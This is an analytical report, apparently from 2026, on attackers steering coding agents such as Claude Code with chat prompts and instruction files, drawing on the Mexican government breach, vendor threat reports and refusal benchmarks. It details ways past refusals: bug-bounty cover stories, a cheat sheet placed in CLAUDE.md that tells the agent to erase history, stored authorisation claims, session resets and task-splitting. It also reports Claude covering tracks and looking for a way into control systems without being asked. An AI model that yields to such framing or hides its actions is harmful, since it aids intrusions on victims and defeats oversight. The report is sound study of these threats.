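Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led Claude to execute 5,317 commands across 34 sessions. The attacker averaged 32 prompts per session and one for about every five commands, and so was far more involved than the operators of the espionage campaign. Claude Code produced about 75 per cent of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of the technical report. Claude once revised an attack script eight times in seven minutes.

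The attacker also used a 17,550-line program to collect data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and send it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which returned 2,597 reports on how the servers were set up, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*. Check Point Research adds that the attacker used these reports to set tasks for new Claude sessions.

SOCRadar lists 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry among the stolen data. Mexico has about 130 million people, so these figures can't be counts of living individuals. Gambit's February post gives "295 civil records", which probably omits the word "million" and, even with it, doesn't match SOCRadar's later figure. The attacker also built a service that looked up taxpayers in the tax authority's live systems, and used real data to forge tax certificates.

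Parts of the record suggest that the attacker was less expert than the one Anthropic described in the extortion case. Miranda (2026), in *USMCA in the age of AI*, says the attacker had intermediate security knowledge and quotes a request to make "a Python or something like that". There may have been more than one attacker. Gambit's February post refers to a small group, while Check Point Research, Oasis Security and Hackread describe a single operator.

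### Why the number of victims varies

Gambit's February post lists the tax authority and "at least 8 other" government organisations. Claims Journal names eight: the tax authority, the national electoral institute, the state governments of Mexico, Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. SOCRadar's list adds Mexico City's health department, which makes nine. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reports ten agencies and a financial institution. That count dates from 1 March, before the technical report, so Gambit may have revised it.

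The total also depends on what counts as a breach. The attacker reached hundreds of servers at the tax authority. SOCRadar lists only an exploited email server for the health department, and only a compromise of the system that manages user accounts for Tamaulipas. At the water utility, the attacker took about 3,500 procurement records but could not get much further, because the utility had patched its systems and managed its passwords better than the others. Oasis Security also mentions regional education platforms among the targets, which are not among the nine.

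### The session of 27 December

SOCRadar says the attacker prepared in November 2025, before the first intrusion, by setting up a structured project, prewritten prompts and approved command patterns. The approved patterns may be commands that the permission settings already let Claude Code run without asking, though SOCRadar does not explain the phrase.

On 27 December, the attacker began a session by claiming to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find and report its security flaws. According to Miranda, the attacker also set three rules: avoid changes that could damage the system, delete all logs, and disable the command history. A real bug bounty might well include the first rule, but the other two would hide the work from the organisation paying for it.

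Claude replied, "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," according to the transcript quoted by Claims Journal. It added that legitimate bug hunters need to document their actions and asked the attacker for verification.

Accounts differ on how much Claude refused. Check Point Research writes that Claude refused requests it had correctly identified as offensive activity. Gambit's February post says only that the guardrails "refused to fully execute" the requests. Claims Journal reports that Claude objected when the attacker added the rules about logs and history, so it might have accepted the supposed test without them. If Claude objected mainly to the concealment, its later cooperation was less of a reversal than "refusal" implies.

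According to Miranda, three minutes after the suspicious prompts the attacker attached a cheat sheet for penetration testers (hired security testers) and asked Claude to add it to CLAUDE.md. Hackread reports that the document was 1,084 lines long, more than five times what Anthropic recommends for such a file, and that it included instructions for Claude to delete history files automatically. Claude had just called that practice a red flag, but the attacker had apparently kept it and put it in a long technical reference.

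Check Point Research writes that the attacker pasted the document into CLAUDE.md, whereas in Miranda's more detailed version the attacker asked Claude to do it. If Miranda is right, the document reached Claude through the conversation before it became a project file, and Claude first complied in response to a chat request, minutes after it had questioned the person making it.

According to SOCRadar, roughly 40 minutes passed between Claude's refusal and code running on a live tax authority server. SOCRadar, Hackread and Miranda do not specify whether the attacker had started a new session by then. Unless the attacker had done so, or Claude Code had condensed the old session, Claude was still working from a document it had received in chat, and this first success is not evidence about instruction files.

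The later sessions are better evidence of what the file did. Check Point Research writes that they inherited the file's rules and techniques, so the attacker did not have to repeat the jailbreak that got past Claude's refusal. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, Claude took further steps without being asked, including copying stored password data and altering timestamps to hide changes. Check Point Research calls this behaviour "consistent with" the cheat sheet, which is weaker than saying the cheat sheet caused it. Claude could have learned from its general training that intruders do these things, and none of the accounts describes a comparable session without the file.

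### What changed besides the location

Of the documented cases, this one comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of chat and an instruction file. The comparison is weak because the attacker changed several things at about the same time.

| | When Claude objected | In later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Chat | CLAUDE.md, plus new requests in chat |
| Content | A bug bounty claim and three rules | A reference on attack techniques |
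| Length | A few instructions | 1,084 lines |
| Framing | Orders to hide the work | Professional guidance for testers |
| Earlier conversation | Claude's objection was in the context | A new session began without it |
| Attacker's effort | Argued with Claude | Rephrased requests when Claude refused |

The new sessions may matter as much as the file. Once Claude had written that the instructions looked suspicious, those words stayed in its context and could influence its next replies. A new session would load the cheat sheet but not the earlier argument. Claude could therefore have become more cooperative even if it was no more lenient towards text in a file than towards the same text in chat.

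The change in content could also explain much of this. An order to delete logs during an attack on a tax authority is easy to recognise as suspicious, but a penetration-testing reference has many legitimate uses, and saving one to a file harms nobody. If the reference did include concealment, those lines appeared alongside many techniques that real testers use.

Companies that studied the logs also emphasise persuasion. Gambit's February post attributes the bypass to the attackers presenting themselves as legitimate testers, and does not mention an instruction file. Oasis Security attributes it to a role-play in which Claude was an elite hacker in a bug bounty programme, and to repeated changes of scenario after the first refusal. Oasis does not mention CLAUDE.md either, though it shows folders named to fit the bug bounty story. The file does appear in accounts based on Gambit's later technical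 report. These explanations are compatible if the attacker kept adjusting the story during the 40 minutes, or used the file to preserve a story that had already worked.

A model can respond differently to the same request on different attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying may succeed for reasons unrelated to the latest change. The Mexican logs record one attacker improvising. They are good evidence that the file spared the attacker from repeating the jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that moving the text into a file overcame Claude's objection.

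### The refusals that continued

Claude still refused some requests after 27 December. An Anthropic representative told reporters that Claude occasionally refused the attacker's demands even as the campaign got under way, according to Claims Journal. A wiki entry on the case, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, lists three kinds of resistance described in the technical report: Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to create particular tools. Hackread reports that the attacker rephrased requests when Claude resisted.

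So the cheat sheet did not prevent every refusal. Check Point Research's account implies that Claude Code loaded it in every later session. If so, Claude sometimes refused with the file in its context, and the requests themselves must still have affected whether it complied.

The accounts of Gambit's report give the number of prompts, commands and sessions but no refusal rate. A researcher with access to the logs, which contain 1,088 prompts, could count Claude's refusals before and after the file appeared, and check whether it refused less at the start of new sessions or for particular kinds of task.

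Claude also went beyond the attacker's requests by suggesting a more dangerous target. According to Dragos's findings, as quoted in the wiki entry, it recognised on its own that the water utility's network might lead to the equipment that controls physical operations, and looked for a way to reach it.

### How the companies and agencies responded

An Anthropic representative told reporters that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. The wording suggests that Gambit's work prompted the investigation, but it does not rule out that Anthropic had detected the activity earlier. Unit 42 traces related activity into June 2026. If Unit 42 is right about the connection, the bans did not stop the attackers.

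The representative also said that Anthropic feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude so that it can learn from them. This is closer to a change in training than anything the company announced after the extortion case, but Claims Journal gives no details. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's newest models at the time, included probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal state. The representative said these probes could disrupt misuse. The accounts of the breach do not identify which version of Claude the attacker used, so it is unclear whether any of the 34 sessions had them.

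OpenAI said that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its usage policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports that GPT-4.1 produced from stolen server data. OpenAI may have been referring to openly malicious requests in ChatGPT, while the automated requests for server analysis looked like ordinary system administration. OpenAI also made the statement in February, before Gambit published the technical report. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* found no post about the case on either company's website, so their accounts come from statements to the press.

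Several of the supposed victims disputed the account. The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government denied any breach of its systems and said the attack had affected only federal networks. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claims. In December, Mexican officials had announced an investigation into breaches at various public institutions, but it is unclear whether this concerned the same attacks.

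Some of these denials are more credible than others. SOCRadar attributes about 13,800 directly stolen voter card records to the electoral institute, a theft small enough for an organisation to miss. Jalisco's denial contradicts the technical report more directly, because the report describes control of the state's central server infrastructure and hidden malware across 20 of its agencies. Oasis Security's list of affected bodies omits Jalisco but may be incomplete. Gambit's account of the tax authority has some support, because Oasis Security found data files that it considered potentially related to a tax administration system.

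The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, notes the denials but classes the breach as harm that occurred. The entry labels its explanation for this classification as AI-generated and bases it on the existing report and expert analysis, so it should not count as another independent confirmation.

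## How widespread was the practice in 2026, and how good is the evidence?

Nobody has published a count of how often criminals steer coding agents with instruction files. In August and September 2026, Cisco Talos (Cisco's threat research group) and Anthropic described at least eight operations that kept standing instructions in skills, memory files or other saved text. Two of these were propaganda operations rather than intrusions. Other attackers in 2026 got similar work from the same agents with short typed prompts and a claim of authorisation, so the files were useful but evidently not essential.

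### Skills, saved instructions and scope files

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Russian espionage group labelled GTG-20006 attacked government, diplomatic and defence organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its Claude workflows registered internet domains, sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up access) and watched for people who had been tricked. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and rewrote it until it went undetected.

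According to Anthropic, the human operator stepped in "primarily to modify Claude Code skills" when the workflows needed refining. The operator was editing the saved instructions that the agent followed, whereas earlier attackers had typed orders. This is the clearest public description of an attacker using files instead of prompts to steer an agent, but it may apply only to part of the operation, because the remark comes at the end of a passage on phishing. Anthropic also writes that Claude moved through victims' networks under the operator's direction and that a human made each targeting decision.

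GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. It saved its target lists, stolen login details, progress notes and standing instructions between sessions, so that a new session could resume a campaign midway. In one workflow, Claude agents searched the software of network appliances for zero-days, flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. The group told these agents to require evidence for their findings and to use the project's memory, much as a careful software team might. The workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anthropic's account does not separate the effect of the standing instructions from the effect of the notes.

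The third group, GTG-50020, was a Russian-speaking criminal operation that had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. Its operator kept a scope file for each target. The file launched a workflow that assigned reconnaissance and exploitation to parallel agents, retested their findings and added the working results to a report before starting on the next domain. From the same infrastructure, the group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

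Legitimate testers also write scope files to record what a client has allowed them to attack. Cisco Talos found one in the workspace of an apparently honest bug hunter. It listed the computers he could test and those he had to leave alone, limited the agent to tests that needed no login, and gave the reward for each class of flaw. A criminal's scope file could look almost identical. The difference is whether the owner of the computers agreed to the testing, and a model cannot determine that from a file the attacker wrote.

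### Doctrine files in influence operations

Anthropic found the same habit among people running influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway public opinion. It reports that they reused text files of doctrine "almost verbatim across hundreds of sessions" and that such operations increasingly rely on persistent memory files instead of individual prompts.

In one case, GTG-84002, a single person ran a Claude persona on a private platform. Anthropic links the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In every session, a master doctrine file gave Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator used Claude to manage about 300 fake influencer accounts, write testimony for others to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and compile files on journalists and members of the European Parliament.

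The other case, GTG-84006, involved people working for the media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition group. They shared an agent platform where each workspace had its own memory files, and over time they added banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection to those files. Anthropic writes that this let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session.

These two operations show that the practice had spread beyond hacking, but they are weak evidence about intrusions. Neither account describes Claude Code loading a CLAUDE.md file, and where the text appears in the model's context depends on the platform. A model also has less reason to object to a document full of political aims than to a plan for breaking into a bank, because political campaigning is legal and common.

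Anthropic records refusals in this part of its report. Claude declined to name real people as militants for a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic, who then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. It also refused parts of the work on an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, whose operator negotiated milder wording and continued. The accounts of the intrusions mention no refusals. Perhaps Claude refused hacking requests less often, or perhaps Anthropic did not consider refusals in those cases worth reporting.

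### The logs that Cisco Talos recovered

Coding agents leave records on the computers where they run. Cisco Talos' August 2026 study examined prompt histories and related files from Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos calls its collection "significant" but does not give the total number of files, sessions or attackers. It chose its published cases to show the breadth of what it found, so their proportions do not indicate how common each method was. It also had much more material on some people than on others. It had 64 sessions from a Brazilian tester and two very long ones from a Chinese-speaking operator, but no conversations from the person whose instruction file it describes in most detail.

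This person, who probably speaks French, stole login details by exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites. In the instruction file, the thief described a project to extract access tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords for programs) from exposed code repositories, test them and copy whatever they unlocked. The thief also instructed the agent to be as thorough as possible, start several research agents before writing code for a new service, and save its results in a fixed format.

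A separate permission file let the agent run commands matching 121 patterns without asking. Some of these commands tested stolen credentials against live services such as GitHub. The file did not affect whether the model was willing to help.

The thief's list of potential targets contained 9,180 computers, and the recovered output came from 54 of them. Talos mentions no authorisation claim in the instruction file. If there was none, this is the closest published example of an agent working under a file that stated a criminal aim fairly openly. But without the conversation, nobody can tell what the thief typed alongside the file, or how often the model refused before the tools existed.

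A Russian-speaking fraudster, whose main project was a chatbot for cheating people out of cryptocurrency, stored an authorisation claim in the agent's memory. He presented himself as a security tester, declared every target approved in advance and asked the model to work without ethical objections. Talos considers this "a more durable form of guardrail evasion than per-prompt manipulation". The claim clearly lasted beyond a single prompt, but Talos does not compare the model's behaviour with and without it, so it is unclear whether the claim made the model more likely to comply.

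Another case suggests that standing files do not reliably secure a model's cooperation. A Spanish-speaking attacker used OpenClaw, a framework for running persistent agents, to build an agent out of configuration files. The files gave it a name, a memory, a set of methods and the identity of a criminal hacker. When the attacker asked it to look for weaknesses in a small application inside the messaging service Telegram, the model refused. The attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The fraudster had claimed permission, while this attacker had openly given the agent a criminal identity. That difference may explain the refusal better than where the text was stored.

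The operators of Hephaestus, an automated attack platform, worded their instructions more carefully, using neutral verbs instead of openly aggressive ones. They divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, so no agent had the whole mission, and used 15 numbered playbooks, each covering one stage. Talos found a series of successful compromises, mainly in Southeast Asia, and almost no sign that a model had objected.

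Talos credits the wording and the division of work for the lack of objections. Both explanations are plausible, but in its August study Talos does not name the models Hephaestus used, and it notes that such toolkits can run on local models with no guardrails. If some of the compromises involved such a model, the lack of objections in those cases would not be evidence about the effect of the wording.

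### When a claim of permission was enough

Most of the evasion Cisco Talos saw was much simpler. Attackers claimed to own the target, or to be taking part in a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people hack systems built for the purpose. The model often accepted these claims without proof.

The fullest example comes from a man who wanted to email tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up to his website, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It kept its main objection when he argued about the law, but reversed its judgement when he claimed that the addresses belonged to his own former users. It also suggested an excuse he had not offered, that the other companies' names on the lists were only internal labels. Elsewhere in the logs, he described those lists as separate audiences that came from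 third parties.

He did this by making one unverified claim in conversation, so a weakness specific to instruction files cannot explain it. Such a weakness might still exist alongside a general tendency to believe users.

Claims of permission did not always work. One model refused to run an attack program against a live website for the Brazilian tester or to make a form for stealing passwords, and asked for written authorisation for the attack. In his other sessions, a short statement that he owned the site or server was enough for it to proceed to active attacks, and one log records about 1.9 million attempted passwords, none of them successful. Another model asked a would-be bug hunter for a link to the bounty programme or a written scope. In some of those conversations, repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was enough for the model to continue.

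A third kind of objection came too late. One attacker told a model he was testing the defences of his home network and got it to build software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object as the real purpose became clear, and kept objecting, but by then he had the basic tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". That describes the outcomes fairly, but its own cases include many refusals, some of them firm. Talos also says that most attackers persuaded the models to comply, but this is hard to turn into a rate without a count of requests and refusals across the collection.

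### Attackers who relied on other methods

The most complete logs of 2026 come from an attacker who put little effort into his instructions. He had installed Claude Code and Codex on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner copied his working folder and gave it to the research group OALABS. The folder documented breaches of at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he typed vague requests and left Claude to find exposed services, write the attack code and collect the data.

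The attacker's prompts were vague about method, but he claimed to have permission. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that he framed all his requests as part of an authorised red-team exercise, in which a company hires people to attack it. When an agent blocked a request, he toned down the wording and stressed the exercise again.

Across more than 1,000 sessions, the logs recorded nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex. According to Help Net Security, most of them came when the attacker asked what the stolen data was worth, and the agents often recognised that selling it did not belong in a legitimate exercise. The attacker still eventually got a list of ways to profit, including extortion. In the 2025 extortion case, the requests also did not fit the cover story, but Anthropic reported no objection by the model.

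These figures do not support a refusal rate of about one per cent. The attacker had stolen his copy of Claude Code from a software developer, and it still contained the developer's earlier sessions. OALABS does not give a separate count for each user. A session can also contain many requests, and the logged violations may leave out cases where a model simply objected in its reply.

Anthropic reports that some affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, also gave Claude general goals, such as finding a use for a stolen password, and let it examine the victim's systems and write the necessary scripts. After one affiliate breached a software provider, it took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, and agents did nearly all the work.

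CyberXero, a Russian-speaking criminal who breaks into networks to sell the access, ran Claude Code with 51 specialised agents for jobs such as scanning, reconnaissance and combining several flaws into one attack. The security company SOCRadar found his working directory open on the internet, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026). One automated run covered 4,708 targets and confirmed access to the administration pages of 429 websites.

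Claude refused CyberXero at times, and he got around the refusals by resetting sessions and by claiming to be running an authorised test on his own systems. The Mexican attacker's new sessions may have got around refusals in much the same way. The number of agents is less informative, because each of the fifty-one could have had either a fragment of the plan or all of it along with a different speciality.

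The operator of Bissa Scanner apparently needed no tricks, or at least none are known. The program searched millions of internet addresses for the React2Shell flaw and stole passwords and keys from the vulnerable ones. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) reports more than 900 confirmed compromises. The operator used Claude Code to read the scanner's code, work out why it missed some targets, review test results and write documentation.

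The DFIR Report mentions neither refusals nor attempts to avoid them. Much of this work resembles ordinary software maintenance, though a model that read the scanner's code closely would have had a good chance of identifying its purpose. The researchers concentrated on the victims and the attacker's infrastructure, so they may also have left out any cover story in the transcripts.

### How the cases came to light

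| Case | How it became known | What the investigators had | Objections by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, GTG-10007, GTG-50020 | Anthropic identified and disrupted them | Anthropic's internal records | None mentioned |
| Talos's cases | Attackers left files exposed online | Conversations, instruction files or both | Several, with no total |
| OALABS's case | The owner of a hacked server copied the attacker's folder | Full session logs | Ten logged policy violations |
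| CyberXero | The attacker left a directory open | Session logs, agent settings and stolen data | Some, number unknown |
| Bissa Scanner | The attacker left a server exposed | More than 13,000 files, including Claude transcripts | None mentioned |

The public learns of a case only if a developer detects the misuse and decides to publish, or if an attacker makes a mistake and a researcher finds the files. Attackers who avoid both are missing from the record, and they are likely to be the more careful ones. The attacker in the OALABS case, by contrast, once asked Claude to improve a CV that contained his full name and location.

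Refused attempts are missing for a different reason. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no victims and no server full of stolen data, so nobody has much reason to investigate. The published cases could look the same even if models turned away nine out of ten would-be attackers. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and says it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Relying on recovered servers may also lead researchers to overestimate the importance of instruction files. A file stays on the disk until someone deletes it, while a conversation on a website leaves little on the attacker's own machine. This is why the French-speaking thief is known only through files, and if he relied mainly on persuasive chat messages, the evidence of that is gone.

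AI developers also have gaps in their detection. Anthropic found its Central African case after a tip from investigators who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and a Kenyan case after a tip from OpenAI. Both were influence operations, but Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed each of the intrusions either.

Researchers kept finding exposed servers late in the year. CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* described another that held agent transcripts, configuration files and stolen credentials across tens of thousands of folders. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 connected agents against organisations in 11 countries. The number of cases found depends partly on how many researchers are searching for open directories.

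The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed control panels for ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, and that most first appeared after GitHub removed the framework's code. This is good evidence that the removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading. But the researchers counted internet addresses, so the figure does not show how many people used ARTEX, whether they attacked anyone, or how they instructed its agents.

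Adding up cases from different companies also risks counting the same attacker twice, because each company uses its own names for attackers. Cisco Talos acknowledges that the Russian-speaking fraudster had already appeared in an earlier publication. When researchers recognise an overlap, it can help corroborate a report. Microsoft described GTG-20006's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, which supports Anthropic's account of the attacks but not its remark about skills.

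### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 banned accounts is the nearest thing to a systematic count. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations. The analysis shows what these attackers used Claude for. For example, they used 560 of the accounts to develop malware.

It also shows that 80 per cent of them misused Claude Code. Coding agents were therefore the usual tool in the sample, but they may not be among all criminals who use AI. The sample leaves out people who use other companies' models, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. A coding agent's session contains commands and their results, so it probably provides enough detail more often than a brief chat does. Within the sample, people who used Claude Code scored no higher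 on Anthropic's risk scale than those who used the chat service or sent requests from their own programs.

In the year Guru and colleagues studied, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half to 56 per cent in the second. They concede that better detection may have contributed, but note that attackers also made more requests about accounts inside a victim's network and fewer about building tools in advance, a change that better detection alone would not obviously produce. But the risk score includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so it could rise as Claude improved even if the attackers stayed the same.

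They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That is very likely true, but their evidence consists of shares, which can rise while the total falls. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers. In Anthropic's September report, one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, while attackers with stolen keys worked under the names of legitimate customers.

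The analysis does not record how the attackers instructed Claude. It does not count the accounts that used an instruction file, a skill or an authorisation claim, or the requests that Claude refused. It also does not compare the banned accounts with those of honest security testers, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often a file full of attack techniques belongs to a criminal.

Anthropic could check whatever records it has kept to see how many of the banned accounts had a CLAUDE.md file and what kind of claim each file contained. It could then compare how often Claude refused with and without such a file. That comparison would be imperfect, since attackers who write elaborate files probably differ from the rest in skill and persistence.

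### Who gains from these reports

Almost everyone who publishes on this subject has something to sell. Anthropic's reports embarrass the company, because criminals used its model to do harm, but they also advertise its ability to catch them. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and drew attention to their safeguards. That claim helps the company sell those models, and it covers only what Anthropic detected. It also means the intrusions in the report involved Anthropic's less capable models. The attacker OALABS described also used models that were at least a generation old when the researchers published.

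Security companies benefit when the threat looks large and existing protection looks poor. SOCRadar's article about the 2025 espionage campaign includes a passage promoting the company's products as a defence against such attacks. Cisco Talos uses its study to urge companies to adopt AI agents in their security teams.

Some of these researchers also have a professional reason to dislike refusals. Cisco Talos complains in *The safety penalty* that guardrails built for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. OALABS ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for reading the attacker's logs, and one of its researchers argues against restricting the models further. People with this experience may be quick to conclude that refusals hinder defenders more than criminals.

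Still, both groups published details that weaken their own case. Talos concluded that guardrails achieved little but also published firm refusals, and OALABS reported that the agents balked at putting a price on stolen data. Both also reported that some of the attackers' projects went badly. The man with the mailing lists spent much of his time asking the model to fix faults it had introduced. His dashboard once listed all 2,050 of his sent messages as delivered, which he did not believe.

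## Why might a model refuse a request in chat but act on it from a file?

The attackers' logs show models refusing some requests and carrying out others, but the attackers usually changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. In Mexico, for example, Claude objected in chat and later worked in new sessions under an instruction file with different content. At least five explanations fit the documented cases. They make different predictions, which controlled experiments can test by changing one thing at a time.

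| Possible explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Refusal training mostly puts the harm in a chat turn | Refusals fall when the same text reaches the model by any other route |
| Instruction files carry authority | Refusals fall when the text is in an instruction file, but not when it is in a tool result |
| The file supplies an authorisation claim | The claim works just as well in chat, and removing it from the file brings the refusals back |
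| A new session removes the earlier refusal from the context | Refusals fall after any restart, with or without a file |
| Training to complete long tasks weakens refusal | The same model refuses less after that training, wherever the request appears |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. No published experiment appears to have compared how often a model refuses the same harmful instructions in a chat turn and in a CLAUDE.md file, so the evidence comes from tests that each cover part of the question.

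### Moving the request into a file

The closest test of whether a request's location affects refusal used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent built into a code editor. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave 204 harmful requests from three public test sets to two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash). In one condition, they typed the request into the chat. In another, they told the model to read the request from a data file and answer it. An answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it was specific and usable.

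Of 816 attempts, 8 succeeded in chat and 8 succeeded from the file. The counts also matched for each model: one success for each Claude model, two for Gemini 3.5 Flash and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation, in which a model checks only what the user types. But the file held data rather than standing guidance, and the user still had to ask in chat for an answer to it. The requests were also so plainly harmful that the models refused nearly all of them. Attackers' requests are often closer to ordinary security work, and for those it might matter more whether the request appears in chat or in a file.

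When Kumar and Maple spread the work over several turns of an ordinary-looking programming job, the same models wrote the harmful content in all 816 cases, and two expert evaluators confirmed every one. Asking for the content as a single code edit had succeeded only 8 times, so presenting the request as code was not enough. The longer job changed the number of turns, the apparent purpose and the earlier conversation all at once, so it is hard to say which mattered.

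*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the finding about files. Its benchmark, JAWS-Bench, tests whether coding agents will write malicious programs on request in three kinds of workspace. The six models with results for all three complied, on average, with 56.2 per cent of requests in an empty folder, 77.7 per cent when the folder held one unfinished malicious file, and 84.0 per cent when it held a whole unfinished project. GPT-4.1's compliance rose from 33 per cent in the empty folder to 98 per cent with one file.

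These files contained partly written programs, though, and no instructions to the agent. The agent also had to write a program from scratch in the empty folder, while in the others it had to fill a gap in existing code, which looks more like routine work. Saha and colleagues found that wording had a large effect within the empty folder too, where GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 15 per cent of requests that used openly malicious terms and 49 per cent of requests that described the same kinds of aim without them. The rise across workspaces may therefore reflect how visible the harm was and have little to do with where the text was.

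Not every model followed the average. Mistral Large's compliance fell from 77 per cent of requests in the empty folder to 57 per cent with one file, and Llama 3.1 70B's compliance also fell. Saha and colleagues suspect that weaker models had trouble making the required edit.

### Talking and acting

A coding agent also differs from a chatbot in that it can act. Two benchmarks presented at the same conference in 2025 test what models do when they can act. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks that take several steps and require tools. BrowserART tests models that control a web browser, and it showed that models that refused a harmful request in chat could still be made to carry it out in the browser.

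Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used AgentHarm to find out where the difference arises. They gave the same harmful requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The models refused between 72.5 and 99.8 per cent of the requests in plain conversation, but between 9.6 and 79.4 per cent when they had the relevant tools and were told to use them. The smallest fall was 15.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Llama 3.1 8B, was 84.4.

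Refusals fell even though the harmful request kept the same wording and never moved into a file, so location cannot be the cause here. Making the tools visible accounted for between 35 and 88 per cent of the total fall, even when the researchers told the model to reply in ordinary prose. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools made little difference.

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well when tools were present, but at the same level of apparent harm, a model with tools was less likely to refuse. The models with tools seem to have detected the harm but refused less often.

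*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models. Up to 66 per cent of the requests that a model refused in chat went through as tool calls. In four of the models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Artificially restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so its weakness is only part of the explanation. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. They counted 219 such cases even with system prompts that reinforced safety.

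How the agent is built matters as well. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of AgentHarm's harmful tasks when they ran as plain tool-calling agents. When the researchers added a step for reasoning about safety and gave the models an explicit way to refuse, both refused more than 90 per cent, with no further training. The ability to refuse was evidently there, but the plain setup did not bring it out. (Failing to refuse didn't always mean doing the damage. GPT-4o's average harm score in the plain setup was 0.31 out of a possible 1.)

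Models may show a similar gap between talking about malware and writing it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites its authors' unpublished tests of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all questions about harmful topics but accepted many more of the matching requests for code, with a gap of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

These results support a broader version of the training explanation, in which models learn to refuse in conversation but only partly carry that habit over to their actions. That would affect a request typed into Claude Code as well as one stored in a file. This explanation remains an inference, because Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell which stage of training produced the gap. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and judged chat replies and tool calls by different methods. The four commercial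 models that Kumar and Maple tested refused about 99 per cent of direct requests inside a coding agent. Newer models may handle plainly harmful requests better in that setting, although the study tested requests for harmful content, not requests to attack a system.

### How much authority does a file have?

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools and websites. A later benchmark, IHEval, tested models on conflicts between these sources. This work mainly addresses outsiders who try to turn a model against its user. A criminal's typed requests and instruction file agree, so there is no conflict for the ranking to resolve.

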